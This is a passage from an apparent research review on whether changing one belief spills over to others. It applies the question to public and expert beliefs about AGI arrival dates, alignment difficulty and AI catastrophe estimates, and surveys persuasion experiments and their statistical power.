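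Other research they cite mostly found little or no spillover. Kyle Peyton raised people's trust in government without changing their support for redistribution. Henning Finseraas and Andreas Kotsadam found that contact with immigrants reduced negative stereotypes but did not change people's views on immigration policy.

Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt found spillover in two experiments with about 3,000 Americans each. They first surveyed everyone and used the answers to map how closely political attitudes were connected. They used this map to predict, before the second survey, which attitudes would change and by how much. They then tried to change a random group's attitude to terrorism or banking in one experiment, and to crime or banking in the other. The targeted attitudes changed and so did others, with those closer to the target on the map typically changing more.

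Both inference and leakage would produce this pattern. Attitudes that are close on the map tend to be about similar things, so a message about crime is likely to contain something that bears directly on policing and very little that bears on farm subsidies. Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt also report that changes in the targeted attitude statistically explained changes in the others, but this result comes from a mediation analysis, which can find an indirect effect where none exists. Their experiments still give reason to expect spillover to fall off with distance, which may be why Coppock and Green found so little between subjects as far apart as railways and veterans' hospitals.

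### Pointing out the connection

Coppock and Green also tested whether people connect their beliefs when shown their own contradictions. Many Americans say they want smaller government but more spending on education. In the second study's two surveys, 30% and 24% of respondents contradicted themselves in this way or the opposite way. A random half of these people received a message that quoted both answers and asked about education again. Everyone then said whether they wanted more or less spending on five other things, including defence, foreign aid and health care for low-income families.

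The message had a large effect on people who had said they wanted smaller government. Coppock and Green averaged the five answers on a scale from −1 (cut everything) to +1 (increase everything). Without the message, these people averaged 0.32 in the first survey and 0.23 in the second, so on balance they wanted more spending. The message lowered these averages by 0.17 and 0.15, more than half in each case. Too few people had contradicted themselves in the other direction to give a clear result.

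Coppock and Green think this could explain why political elites' views are correlated even though a change in one view doesn't seem to carry over to another. A member of Congress who takes an inconsistent position soon hears about it from party leaders, interest groups and commentators, and after enough of this the member's positions line up. The experiment shows that ordinary people respond to one reminder, but it doesn't directly test whether elites acquired their views through years of reminders.

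Something similar could happen among people who work on AI risk. Suppose a researcher tells colleagues that AGI is three years away but that the chance of catastrophe is only 1%. If most of them expect AGI soon and are very worried, someone will probably ask how those two numbers fit together. The researcher might then raise the 1%, or decide that AGI is further off. Many such conversations would produce a correlation between AGI dates and catastrophe estimates. A short text about dates would still produce no spillover in an experiment, because nobody asks the participants how their two estimates fit together.

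A weaker prompt may not be enough. In *Evaluating Dynamic Constraint in Belief Systems* (2025), the sociologist Turgut Keskintürk gave 2,414 Americans information about either income inequality (the Trump and White graph) or social mobility, which is how easily people move up or down the economic ladder. Some participants also read a sentence linking the two subjects, and a control group saw neither. Keskintürk preregistered the prediction that beliefs about the other subject would change only when people read the linking sentence.

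The information had large effects on the beliefs it targeted, but beliefs about the other subject did not detectably change, with or without the linking sentence. In *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*, an earlier account of the experiment, Keskintürk adds that the effects with the sentence were in the expected direction but very imprecise, so they don't show that such prompts are useless. The sentence was also tentative. The inequality version mentioned that "some experts suggest" a possible link with differences in mobility, but didn't explain the link or give its direction. Coppock and Green's message was much harder to evade because it quoted people's own words.

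Keskintürk also showed participants their answers about both subjects and asked whether they were consistent. Most thought they were. Many of the less sure participants wrote that the issues were complicated, which was a fair answer because rising inequality does not strictly imply falling mobility.

Keskintürk, who nearly left his own null results unpublished, writes that he knows at least a dozen people who have looked for dynamic constraint, usually with mixed or negative results, and that almost all such researchers leave their trials unpublished. If he is right, the published experiments probably exaggerate how often spillover occurs.

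### When changes did spread

The largest clear spillover comes from conversations about conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. In the first experiment, 774 of them then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model. The model argued against the theory with a randomly chosen 60% of them and discussed something unrelated with the rest, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. The arguments reduced belief in the theory by 16.8 points more than the unrelated conversations did, on a scale from 0 to 100.

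Participants also rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after the conversation. For the theories they had not discussed with the model, average belief fell by 3.1 points among people who had heard the arguments and rose by 1.6 points in the control group. This difference of 4.7 points is 28% of the effect on the discussed theory. The spillover was larger for theories that participants had believed beforehand. Belief in these fell by 9.4 points among people who had heard the arguments and by 3.3 points in the control group, a difference of 6.1 points, or 36% of the effect on the discussed theory.

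Two months later, belief in the theory under discussion had not risen again, and the groups still differed by 5.3 points (95% interval 2.3 to 8.4) in their belief in other theories they had believed. This makes it unlikely that participants were only trying to please the researchers on the day.

It is less clear that people inferred one belief from another. Someone who learns why the moon landings could not have been faked has learned almost nothing about who killed President Kennedy. But they may have learned a general lesson, such as that large secrets are hard to keep or that their favourite websites are unreliable, which would be a good reason to doubt other theories. Or the conversation may have weakened a general tendency to see plots everywhere, which would be a shared disposition. People who believe one of the 15 theories tend to believe the others. The scale's reported internal consistency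 of 0.90 implies an average correlation of nearly 0.4 between theories, compared with 0.22 between the op-ed subjects among elites.

The model's instructions make the spillover even harder to interpret. Costello and colleagues told it to persuade people that their theory was unsupported, and also to make their beliefs less conspiratorial. If the model followed the second instruction by criticising conspiracy thinking in general, the conversation directly affected belief in the other theories, and the exclusion restriction fails. An AI risk study that told a chatbot to argue for a late AGI date and "make the user less worried about AI" would have the same problem.

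Later experiments show fairly convincingly that people change their minds about the theory they discuss because of the evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, removed possible causes one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people. The effect on belief changed little when the researchers told participants that the AI would try to persuade them, halved the length of its replies, or replaced the conversation with one message tailored to the participant. It shrank substantially only when they told the model to persuade without facts or arguments. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that describing the model to participants as an expert rather than an AI also made no detectable difference.

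But the more specific the evidence against one theory, the less it bears on the others. If people changed their minds about one plot because of facts particular to it, something broader must have changed their minds about the rest.

Coppock and Green mention another case in which persuasion spread. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla sent canvassers to voters' doors to talk about transgender rights, and the conversations also affected opinions on gay rights. The two subjects are closely related, and a conversation about prejudice against one group could easily include reasons to reject prejudice against the other.

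The experiments by Patrick Liu, Yamil Velez and Scott Clifford are more informative about inference. The researchers wanted to know why fact-checks reliably correct people's beliefs but hardly change their attitudes. In *When Information Affects Attitudes*, they suggest that the corrected beliefs often have little to do with why people hold the attitude. For example, someone might oppose a new railway mainly because they think it will run over budget. Convincing them that it will carry more passengers than they expected may not affect their opposition much, but good evidence that it will stay within budget might.

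The experiments support this, since attitudes changed most, and for longest, when the arguments were against the belief a person had called central. This is close to the prediction that spillover should be larger for people with wider conditional gaps, except that the experiments used each person's own account of their reasons instead of the numbers. Another possible explanation is that someone who has just told the researchers that the budget is their main objection to the railway may feel awkward about still opposing it after losing the argument about the budget.

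### What carries over to AI risk

A voter can stop supporting train subsidies and still oppose a flat tax without contradicting themselves. Beliefs about AI risk are less independent, because several of the cruxes are premises of one argument. For example, Ana's catastrophe estimate of 15% was the product of three probabilities. If an argument about alignment lowers the first, the chance of unintended goals, from 60% to 40% and she keeps the other two, her estimate has to fall to 10%. The spillover ratio is then 5/20, or 0.25, and she can avoid this spillover only by being inconsistent or by changing another number.

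The same calculation gives her no reason to change her other premises. Reducing the number of machines with unintended goals doesn't make a society any better at stopping the ones that seek power. People who reason well could therefore show a lot of spillover from a crux to the catastrophe estimate and very little from one crux to another. (Arrival dates are an exception, because an early date leaves less time for both research and regulation.) If researchers averaged the spillover across all the non-target beliefs, as Coppock and Green did across policy issues, the near-zero effects between cruxes would dilute the effect on the catastrophe estimate, perhaps enough to hide it.

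The op-eds are thus a reasonable guide to how changing one crux affects most other cruxes, but a poor guide to how it affects the catastrophe estimate. The inequality graphs and the experiments by Liu and colleagues are better models for that, though still imperfect, because whether an unequal economy is unfair depends partly on a person's values. Two people can agree on how unequal an economy is, disagree about whether it is fair, and both be consistent. A catastrophe estimate is a probability, so it leaves less room for differences in values and should follow more closely from the probabilities of the events that would lead to catastrophe.

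Whether it does so in practice depends on where people get their estimates. Ana got hers by multiplying, but most members of the public have probably never broken the question down. Someone who answers 5% because it seems a sensible number for an unlikely disaster may treat it as a separate opinion, much as Coppock and Green's readers treated the flat tax. Forecasters and AI safety researchers are more likely to have worked through the steps, so there is reason to expect more spillover among them. But the elites in the op-ed experiment understood better than most people which political views go together, and there was still no clear sign that they carried a change from one view to the next.

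The conspiracy dialogues suggest a different risk, that researchers will find a large and lasting spillover and wrongly conclude that people inferred it from the belief the experiment targeted. In those dialogues, a conversation about one conspiracy theory also lowered belief in many others. Similarly, if a text argues that AGI is far off because AI researchers have a long history of predicting breakthroughs too early, a reader might reasonably conclude that these researchers are also wrong about alignment, power-seeking and catastrophe. A text arguing for the same date because chip factories take many years to build would give readers much less reason to doubt researchers on other subjects. If both texts changed expected dates equally but only the one about failed predictions lowered catastrophe estimates, the later date probably didn't cause the drop.

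The most relevant number for planning a study is the ratio of about 0.2 from the inequality graphs, but its interval is too wide to rely on. The invented early-arrival study also used a ratio of 0.2, which assumes that everyone makes the full inference from a conditional gap of 20 points. The experiments on politics give little support to that assumption. If participants adjust their catastrophe estimates by only half as much as they should, a 10-point effect on the target belief produces a 1-point spillover, and the researchers need about 5,000 people per group instead of 1,250.

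A more persuasive message would bring that number down again, and the work on conspiracy theories is encouraging. A single message tailored to each person's reasons worked about as well as a conversation and is much easier to check. In the specimen design, the researchers could ask on day 1 why people expect AGI when they do, have a language model write a reply to each person's reasons before day 8, and have raters remove anything that bears on another crux. If this doubled the target effect to 20 points, a study in which people made only half the inference would again need about 1,250 people per group. An effect that large may be optimistic, because popular conspiracy theories tend to have strong evidence against them and nobody has comparably strong evidence about when AGI will arrive.

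## Experiments that change when people expect advanced AI

At least one published experiment has tried to change when people expect advanced AI to arrive. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some Americans, chosen at random, that AI would replace workers within a few years, and told others that it would take decades. The date made little difference to how much people worried about losing their jobs. Other researchers have varied what people hear or see about AI without addressing when it will arrive. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that changes when people expect AGI and then measures both their view of alignment and how likely they think a catastrophe is.

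### Job-replacing AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060

Menon and Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), an article from Menon's university, UC Merced, describes what they read. Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. One group read that this "transformative AI" would arrive in 2026, another in 2030 and the third in 2060. A control group read nothing about timelines.

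All participants then estimated when automation would take over their own job and other people's, and rated their confidence in those estimates. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for several policies, including a universal basic income, job retraining, limits on automation and more money for AI research.

Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, the idea that people think about distant events more abstractly than near ones. Readers of the 2026 text were not the most worried, although they should have been if closeness makes a threat more worrying. Support for the policies barely changed either. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three texts, readers were somewhat more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group.

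UC Merced's article is confusing on this point. It first reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious. It later reports that only the text about 2060 significantly raised worry about job loss, and that people who read that AI was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than people who read that it was far off. These later details agree with Menon and Zhang's abstract, so the texts probably raised worry a little, and an earlier date had no detectable additional effect.

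The 2060 result doesn't necessarily mean that a distant date worries people more than a near one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the 2026, 2030 and 2060 texts raised worry by 0.08, 0.09 and 0.13 standard deviations. With about 610 people in each group, one text's effect has to exceed roughly 0.11 to be significant, so only the 2060 text's effect would be significant. Pooling the three texts would give an effect of 0.10, which is also significant because the pooled group is three times as large. But the difference between the 2026 and 2060 texts would be only 0.05, which is less than its standard error.

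The researchers suggest that the difference, if real, arose because readers found 2060 more credible. That would be compatible with inference. A nurse who assumed that no machine would ever do her job might dismiss 2026 as hype but accept 2060. She would then expect automation *sooner* than before, and might start to worry. A 40-year-old who already expected automation in 2045 should worry less after reading the 2060 text, since he will have retired by then. Participants answered questions only once, after reading the text, so the survey cannot show whose views moved in which direction.

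### Did the texts change the expected date?

UC Merced's article reports that, after reading the texts, people thought automation might come "somewhat sooner" but did not meaningfully change their views on when job losses would occur. In the same article, Menon and Zhang say that people "don't dramatically revise their expectations" even when told that human-level AI is a few years away.

If a message barely changes the belief it targets, that change will have almost no effect on other beliefs. Suppose the 2026 text moved expected dates by 0.1 standard deviations compared with the 2060 text, and the spillover ratio was 0.2, the best estimate from the inequality graphs. Worry would then differ by 0.02 standard deviations between the groups, and detecting that would take about 39,000 people per group. Even if the texts had moved dates by half a standard deviation, the study would have needed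 about 1,570 people per group at that ratio, more than twice as many as it had.

One likely reason for the weak effect is that the texts relied on expert predictions. Someone who expects automation in 2045 has little reason to switch to 2026 just because unnamed experts said so. Costello and colleagues found that their AI system was much less effective at changing beliefs about conspiracy theories when it had to argue without facts, and the same may be true for beliefs about when automation will happen.

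Comparing the texts was still a good choice, because all three groups read about the same threatened professions, so any general alarm from reading about job losses should be similar in each. The pooled effect on worry, however, could come entirely from the list of professions rather than the date.

Policy views were also hard to shift in earlier experiments on automation. In her doctoral dissertation, Zhang studied how expert forecasts about automation affect Americans' beliefs about work and their policy preferences. The Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019) summarises three of her experiments, in which raising awareness of workplace automation did not increase support for policies that prepare workers for it.

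In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022) gave random groups of Americans and Germans scientific findings on how automation is likely to affect the labour market. This reduced their concerns, though the response depended on their prior beliefs about the future. But telling people that automation will probably do less damage than they feared is a direct argument about its consequences. The AI risk equivalent would be a text arguing that alignment is easy, which would not test whether changing when people expect advanced AI also changes how risky they think it is.

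### Political statements about AI and jobs

A much larger experiment varied the tone of an argument about AI rather than when advanced AI was expected to arrive. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Randomly assigned groups read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician, and a control group read none. The optimistic politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement combined the two and stressed that the future was uncertain.

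Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing, so most of them must at least have understood it. They then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, wrote two arguments for their answer, and chose whether to support a petition. The table gives each statement's effect compared with the control group, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
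|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses as an argument | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign any petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | No clear effect |

Demand for intervention was already high, at 64% in the control group. Readers of the pessimistic and optimistic statements differed by 9.3 points on intervention and by 15 points on mentioning job losses. The content of the statements had less effect on support for specific policies. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education by similar amounts. Support varied with the statement for only a few policies, such as a robot tax, which readers of the pessimistic statement favored more than readers of the optimistic one.

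The experiment can't show that people came to expect more job losses and therefore wanted more intervention, because Battiston and colleagues asked about AI's effect on employment before anyone read a statement. What participants wrote about job losses afterwards is weaker evidence of a changed belief, since they had just read a politician's paragraph on the subject and answered questions about it. Each statement also promised particular policies, so it could have changed people's views on policy directly.

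After the statements, the researchers asked one question about a future event: how likely participants were to lose their own job to AI or automation within five years. The answers did not differ significantly between the groups. If anything, readers of the statements were slightly more optimistic about keeping their jobs. So people argued more about job losses in general after the pessimistic statement, but did not conclude that their own job was in greater danger.

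Two findings are useful for planning a study of AI risk. First, the optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had started out pessimistic about AI and jobs, and the pessimistic statement increased concern about job losses mostly among people who had started out optimistic. An early-arrival text may similarly have little effect on participants who already expect AGI by 2035. Second, when the researchers questioned 2,991 participants again a couple of months later, they found no remaining differences in demand for intervention or for any specific policy, although an American election and the collapse of the German government had happened in between.

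### Showing people what AI can do

A demonstration might change expected dates more than a forecast does, because people can see the evidence. According to Battiston and colleagues, Anelli and co-authors (2025) showed workers videos of language models performing the task those workers did most often in their occupation. The videos affected support for policies that restrict technology, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not support for ordinary redistribution. This effect is more selective than that of the political statements, and it makes sense if the workers were thinking about the technology rather than economic insecurity in general.

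Using AI had a different effect in Britain. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) ran an online experiment with 1,041 working-age adults, some of whom used generative AI. Using it made them more positive about the technology and more supportive of progressive social policy, but did not make them feel that their jobs were at greater risk. If perceived job risk was the belief that should have produced that support, then the target belief did not change but the non-target belief did. In Coppock and Green's scheme, this means that using AI affected policy views by some other route.

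It is hard to design a demonstration that changes only one belief. A worker who watches a model write a competent legal brief learns that AI is further along than she thought, so she should expect advanced AI sooner. She may also learn that the model is polite, useful and does what she asks, which is a reason to think alignment is easier. If her estimate of the chance of catastrophe stayed the same, the two lessons might have cancelled out. A demonstration would work better in an experiment if every group saw the same model complete the same task, and only the evidence about how fast models had improved differed between groups.

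### From danger back to capability

Researchers can also test the reverse, whether arguments about AI's dangers change people's expectations about its progress. In one condition of *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans read excerpts from articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms from AI. Before and after reading, they answered the same six questions about AI replacing human work. Two of the questions were about whether AI would equal or surpass doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years, which is close to asking when AI will reach that level.

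After reading, participants were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society. Their average answer on the six work questions hardly changed, and the data were about seven times as likely if there was no shift as if there was one. This suggests that people can become more worried about AI without expecting it to be more capable.

But the average also includes questions about whether people would *prefer* an AI doctor or teacher. Someone frightened by the articles might expect more capable AI but want less to do with it, and the two changes would cancel out. Results for the separate questions were inconclusive. The study also had no comparison group that read something else, so answering the questions twice could have affected the results.

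### What follows for arrival dates and danger

A survey from autumn 2026 confirms that people who expect AI to be more capable also expect it to do more harm to jobs. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared American workers with staff at Anthropic, the AI company that published the study. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030, against 5% of the workers. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

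Such similar links would be surprising if people had picked up both beliefs from colleagues in the AI industry. But the survey results could mean either that people infer one belief from the other or that a general pessimism about AI leads to both, and Menon and Zhang's texts changed when people expected advanced AI too little to distinguish between these explanations.

The null result on job worry would have been striking if the texts had clearly convinced people to expect advanced AI sooner. An earlier date should make people worry about their jobs more readily than it raises their estimates of catastrophe. A 40-year-old legal clerk who comes to expect automation in 2030 instead of 2060 only has to notice that she will still be working. To raise her catastrophe estimate, she also has to believe that researchers or governments will run out of time. If people had accepted the earlier date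 and still felt no more worried about their jobs, there would be little reason to expect them to raise their catastrophe estimates.

Job worries could also mislead in the other direction. The clerk might be alarmed by automation in 2030 while expecting the systems involved to be perfectly obedient, since an obedient machine can still take her job. A large effect on worry about jobs would then be no evidence about her view of alignment. Policy support is an even less direct measure, because two people can agree on the date and the danger but disagree about whether a basic income would help.

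Two registered experiments may add evidence, but neither has posted results. *Anticipating AI* (Fossett et al., 2026) studies beliefs about technological progress and decisions about what to learn. Its design is private so that participants don't find out about it. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026) plans to show 1,500 people either a video about technology replacing workers, a video about technology making workers more productive, or an unrelated economics lesson. It will then measure support for AI regulation and expectations about jobs and income, but not beliefs about when advanced AI will arrive or about catastrophe.

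Bottan and Preuss will also open the questions with "Thinking about the advances in AI tools…" for a random half of participants. If the videos change views on AI regulation only in that half, people may need a reminder before they apply a general lesson about technology to AI. But with about 250 people for each combination of video and wording, the study could reliably detect only a fairly large difference between the halves, around 0.35 standard deviations.

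The simplest next step would be to repeat Menon and Zhang's comparison, but give reasons for each date, ask participants for their expected dates before and after reading, and add questions about alignment and catastrophe. The 2026 text is out of date, but the public's expectations could still move a lot. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median member of the public answered 2037, the median expert 2030 and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of predicting events) 2028.

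Telling people about that gap would be honest and might well lead them to expect advanced AI sooner. But they would also learn that experts take AI more seriously than they do, which could raise their estimates of the chance of catastrophe regardless of when they expect advanced AI. For comparison, a second group could read the evidence for faster progress without being told who believes it.

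## Experiments that argue AI could cause catastrophe

Most experiments on AI risk present arguments that AI could cause catastrophe, rather than arguments for one of the cruxes. The target belief is then the catastrophe estimate, and the cruxes are the non-target beliefs. Inferring the cruxes from that estimate means reasoning backwards, from a conclusion to its premises.

A consistent person should do this quite readily. Ana gives a 60% chance that the first advanced AI systems will have unintended goals and a 15% chance of catastrophe, and she thinks a catastrophe can happen only if the goals are unintended. Learning that a catastrophe was coming would therefore make her certain of unintended goals, while learning that none was coming would lower their probability to 53% (45 of the remaining 85 points). By Jeffrey's formula, an argument that raises her catastrophe estimate by 10 points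 should raise her probability of unintended goals by 4.7 points, provided it doesn't change those conditional probabilities of 100% and 53%.

Nobody appears to have published a randomized experiment that argues for catastrophe and then measures all the cruxes, but five studies include parts of that design. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) showed people alarming headlines. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* gave people short arguments and asked for a probability of catastrophe before and after. Field's survey of AI experts included a randomly assigned reading. Greg Kestin and Nate Soares surveyed an audience at Harvard for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Hou and colleagues had one group read warnings about AI as part of a larger experiment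 on human-like wording.

| Study | People | Comparison | Cruxes measured | Measure of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 | People who read no headlines | None | Rating scales |
| AI Impacts | About 570 | People who read about AI and music | None | Probability |
| Field | 111 | People who read a news story about AI | Several, as statements to agree or disagree with | Agreement that the risks are overstated |
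| Kestin and Soares | 89 | The same people beforehand | None | Seven ranges of probability |
| Hou and colleagues | 97 | The same people beforehand | Loss of control, safety testing | None |

### How far the arguments moved people

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Randomly assigned groups each read five headlines with short opening texts about one topic: existential threats from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so the groups' texts differed in content but not much in style.

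Participants then rated the likelihood that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various harms. The existential headlines raised ratings for existential harms by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points. Relative to the length of the scale, this was about half the rise on the five-point scale, and it was not significant after correcting for the number of tests.

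These ratings are a poor substitute for an estimate of how likely catastrophe is, because a person can think AI is capable of ending humanity and also think it almost certainly won't. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that the question mixed up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, and asked about the two separately in the later experiments.

AI Impacts asked participants how likely it was that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment. Each then read one of eleven texts, rated how compelling it was, and gave the probability again. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. Across the ten texts that were genuine arguments, the average rise was 1.3 percentage points. If people who changed their answer were equally likely to raise or lower their estimate, a split at least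 this uneven would occur about 7% of the time.

An effect this small makes spillover nearly impossible to detect. If everyone reasoned like Ana, a rise of 1.3 points in the catastrophe estimate would raise the probability of unintended goals by 0.6 points. Detecting that would take about 13,000 people per group, even if the analysis used everyone's earlier answers.

The Harvard audience changed its estimates more. Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI could kill everyone. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 answered both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Afterwards, 29 people chose a higher range and 6 chose a lower one.

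An hour of argument should be more persuasive than a paragraph, but without a control group nobody can say how much of the 6 points came from the arguments. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to give higher numbers after hearing a speaker argue that AI is dangerous. The listeners had also chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, found a similar change in ten small surveys of Americans and Dutch people. On average, the 500 participants put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a century at 13.5% before reading an article or watching a video about the danger, and at 20.3% afterwards. These surveys had no control group either.

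### Counterarguments, buttons and a text about music

How AI Impacts presented its questions and arguments mattered about as much as what the arguments said. In the first of its four rounds, each argument came with a list of counterarguments. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. Chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 21 to 7 only about 1% of the time. Many of those who lowered their estimates still called the argument fairly compelling. In two later rounds AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, and estimates rose on average. AI Impacts did not randomly assign people to see the counterarguments, so the rounds may have differed in other ways.

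Kestin also raised counterarguments at Harvard, and estimates still rose. One difference is that Soares could answer them. A reader of the AI Impacts survey suggested following each counterargument with a reply, which would be easy to test. The specimen design avoids the problem by presenting the other side's case last.

The answer format also changed the results. Participants answered by typing a number, moving a slider or clicking a button for a range. Those with sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same point twice. Those with buttons gave substantially lower initial estimates, perhaps because options such as "less than 1%" made a low answer seem normal.

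That finding makes the Harvard numbers harder to interpret. Kestin and Soares offered seven ranges, and the median answer before the talk was the middle one, 40–60%. Some of the audience may have thought catastrophe about as likely as not, while others may have picked the middle option because they were unsure what to say. Asking people to type a number avoids both this problem and the imprecision of sliders.

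The control text in AI Impacts' survey argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, but the survey introduced it, like the other texts, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. The control text raised estimates more than two of the ten genuine arguments did, and participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. A reader on the forum LessWrong pointed out that it may simply be a compelling argument about music. The introduction could also have affected estimates, since it presented every text as being about a threat. A control text about restoring bridges therefore shouldn't carry any label that links it to AI or danger.

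### Comparing arguments by crux

The AI Impacts survey tested many arguments at once, but it may not show which crux matters most to people. The table groups its ten genuine arguments by how much they raised estimates. AI Impacts did not match the arguments to cruxes, and the matching here is approximate.

| Argument | Closest crux | Effect on estimates |
|---|---|---|
| People who gain far more power may want things others find catastrophic | None (misuse by people) | Among the largest |
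| AI could help people make catastrophic tools | None (misuse by people) | Among the largest |
| Events could move too fast for people to stay in control | Society's response | Among the largest |
| AI would be like a second, more capable species | Power-seeking | Middling |
| Capable AI agents would have goals that conflict with ours | Difficulty of alignment | Middling |
| People could lose control because AI outperforms them | Society's response | Middling |
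| Nobody understands how powerful AI systems work | Difficulty of alignment | Among the smallest |
| Competition between many agents could end badly | Society's response | Among the smallest |
| AI will have huge effects, and some could be terrible | None | Among the smallest |
| Experts take the risk seriously | None | The smallest |

The cruxes do not explain the order of the arguments. Arguments about society's response appear throughout the table. The top two arguments are about people doing harm with AI. Someone could accept both while believing that alignment is easy and that AI will never seek power.

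Differences between individual arguments may also be mostly due to chance. With 500 people and eleven texts, about 45 people read each one. If changes in the estimate had a standard deviation of 15 points (an assumption, but plausible when some people use sliders), a difference between two arguments would have to be about 6 points to be significant, which is more than four times the arguments' average effect.

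None of the texts was about when advanced AI will arrive, and the survey's AI Impacts question would have been a poor way to test one that was. The question was about what would happen *if* humanity develops very advanced AI. Someone who doubted this would happen before 2100 and then became convinced it would should raise their estimate of catastrophe by 2100, but they could reasonably give the same answer to the survey question.

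The text about expert opinion may have reassured many participants, which could explain its result. According to readers of the survey, it mentioned that experts put the chance of human extinction at around 5%. Participants' own estimates had a median of 11% and a mean of 24%. The 2060 forecast in Menon and Zhang's experiment may have had a similar effect on people who expected automation sooner.

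*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) aimed to find which messages about AI would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans repeatedly chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Here too, messages about existential risk did badly, ranking lowest, while those about jobs and children ranked highest. Someone might fully believe that AI could end humanity and still find a message about their children a better reason to write to a senator, so the rankings are weak evidence of which arguments change beliefs.

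### Newcomers and experts

At Harvard, the people who knew the least about the subject changed their estimates the most. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it before.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
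| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups had started with similar estimates, so the experts were not already too worried to become more so. They may instead have heard the argument before and already taken it into account. The apparent fall among experts is much less certain, because it comes from two people, who must have lowered their estimates by about 20 points each, or roughly one range on the survey.

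Kestin and Soares asked listeners about their earlier familiarity only after the event. A listener who had just learned a lot might decide that they had known very little before, which would make newcomers seem more persuadable than they are. Asking beforehand would remove this problem.

Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have gained more from the counterarguments. For example, Kestin asked whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. If that persuaded the two experts who lowered their estimates, they inferred less danger from an easier alignment problem. A study of cruxes should look for this kind of reasoning, but the survey didn't ask about alignment. It also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which largely settles another crux, whether society will respond in time, so someone who left the talk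 newly confident in governments couldn't show it in their estimate.

Field's survey suggests another link between familiarity and concern. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS (a leading machine learning conference), and 111 replied. Respondents were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated if they were more familiar with the term "instrumental convergence", a name for the main argument that AI would seek power. The correlation was weak (r = −0.23). Field suggests that some experts may be skeptical because they don't know the research. The correlation could equally arise because people who already worry about AI read more about it.

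The readings were a small test of Field's suggestion. The survey software randomly assigned each expert one of four texts:

- an excerpt in which the AI researcher Stuart Russell sets out fears about alignment
- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning that is mostly about other technologies
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of rapid AI progress in the near future
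- a news story from *WIRED* about a technique that could block malicious uses of AI, which served as the baseline.

The experts rated nine statements before and after reading. Several were close to the cruxes, including the claims that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that people can always switch off an AI that misbehaves. Another, that catastrophic risks are overstated, could stand in for the catastrophe estimate. Of the five studies, this one has the design closest to a full test of how the cruxes move together, but it had too few participants, didn't ask for numerical probabilities, and didn't use a text that argues for only one crux.

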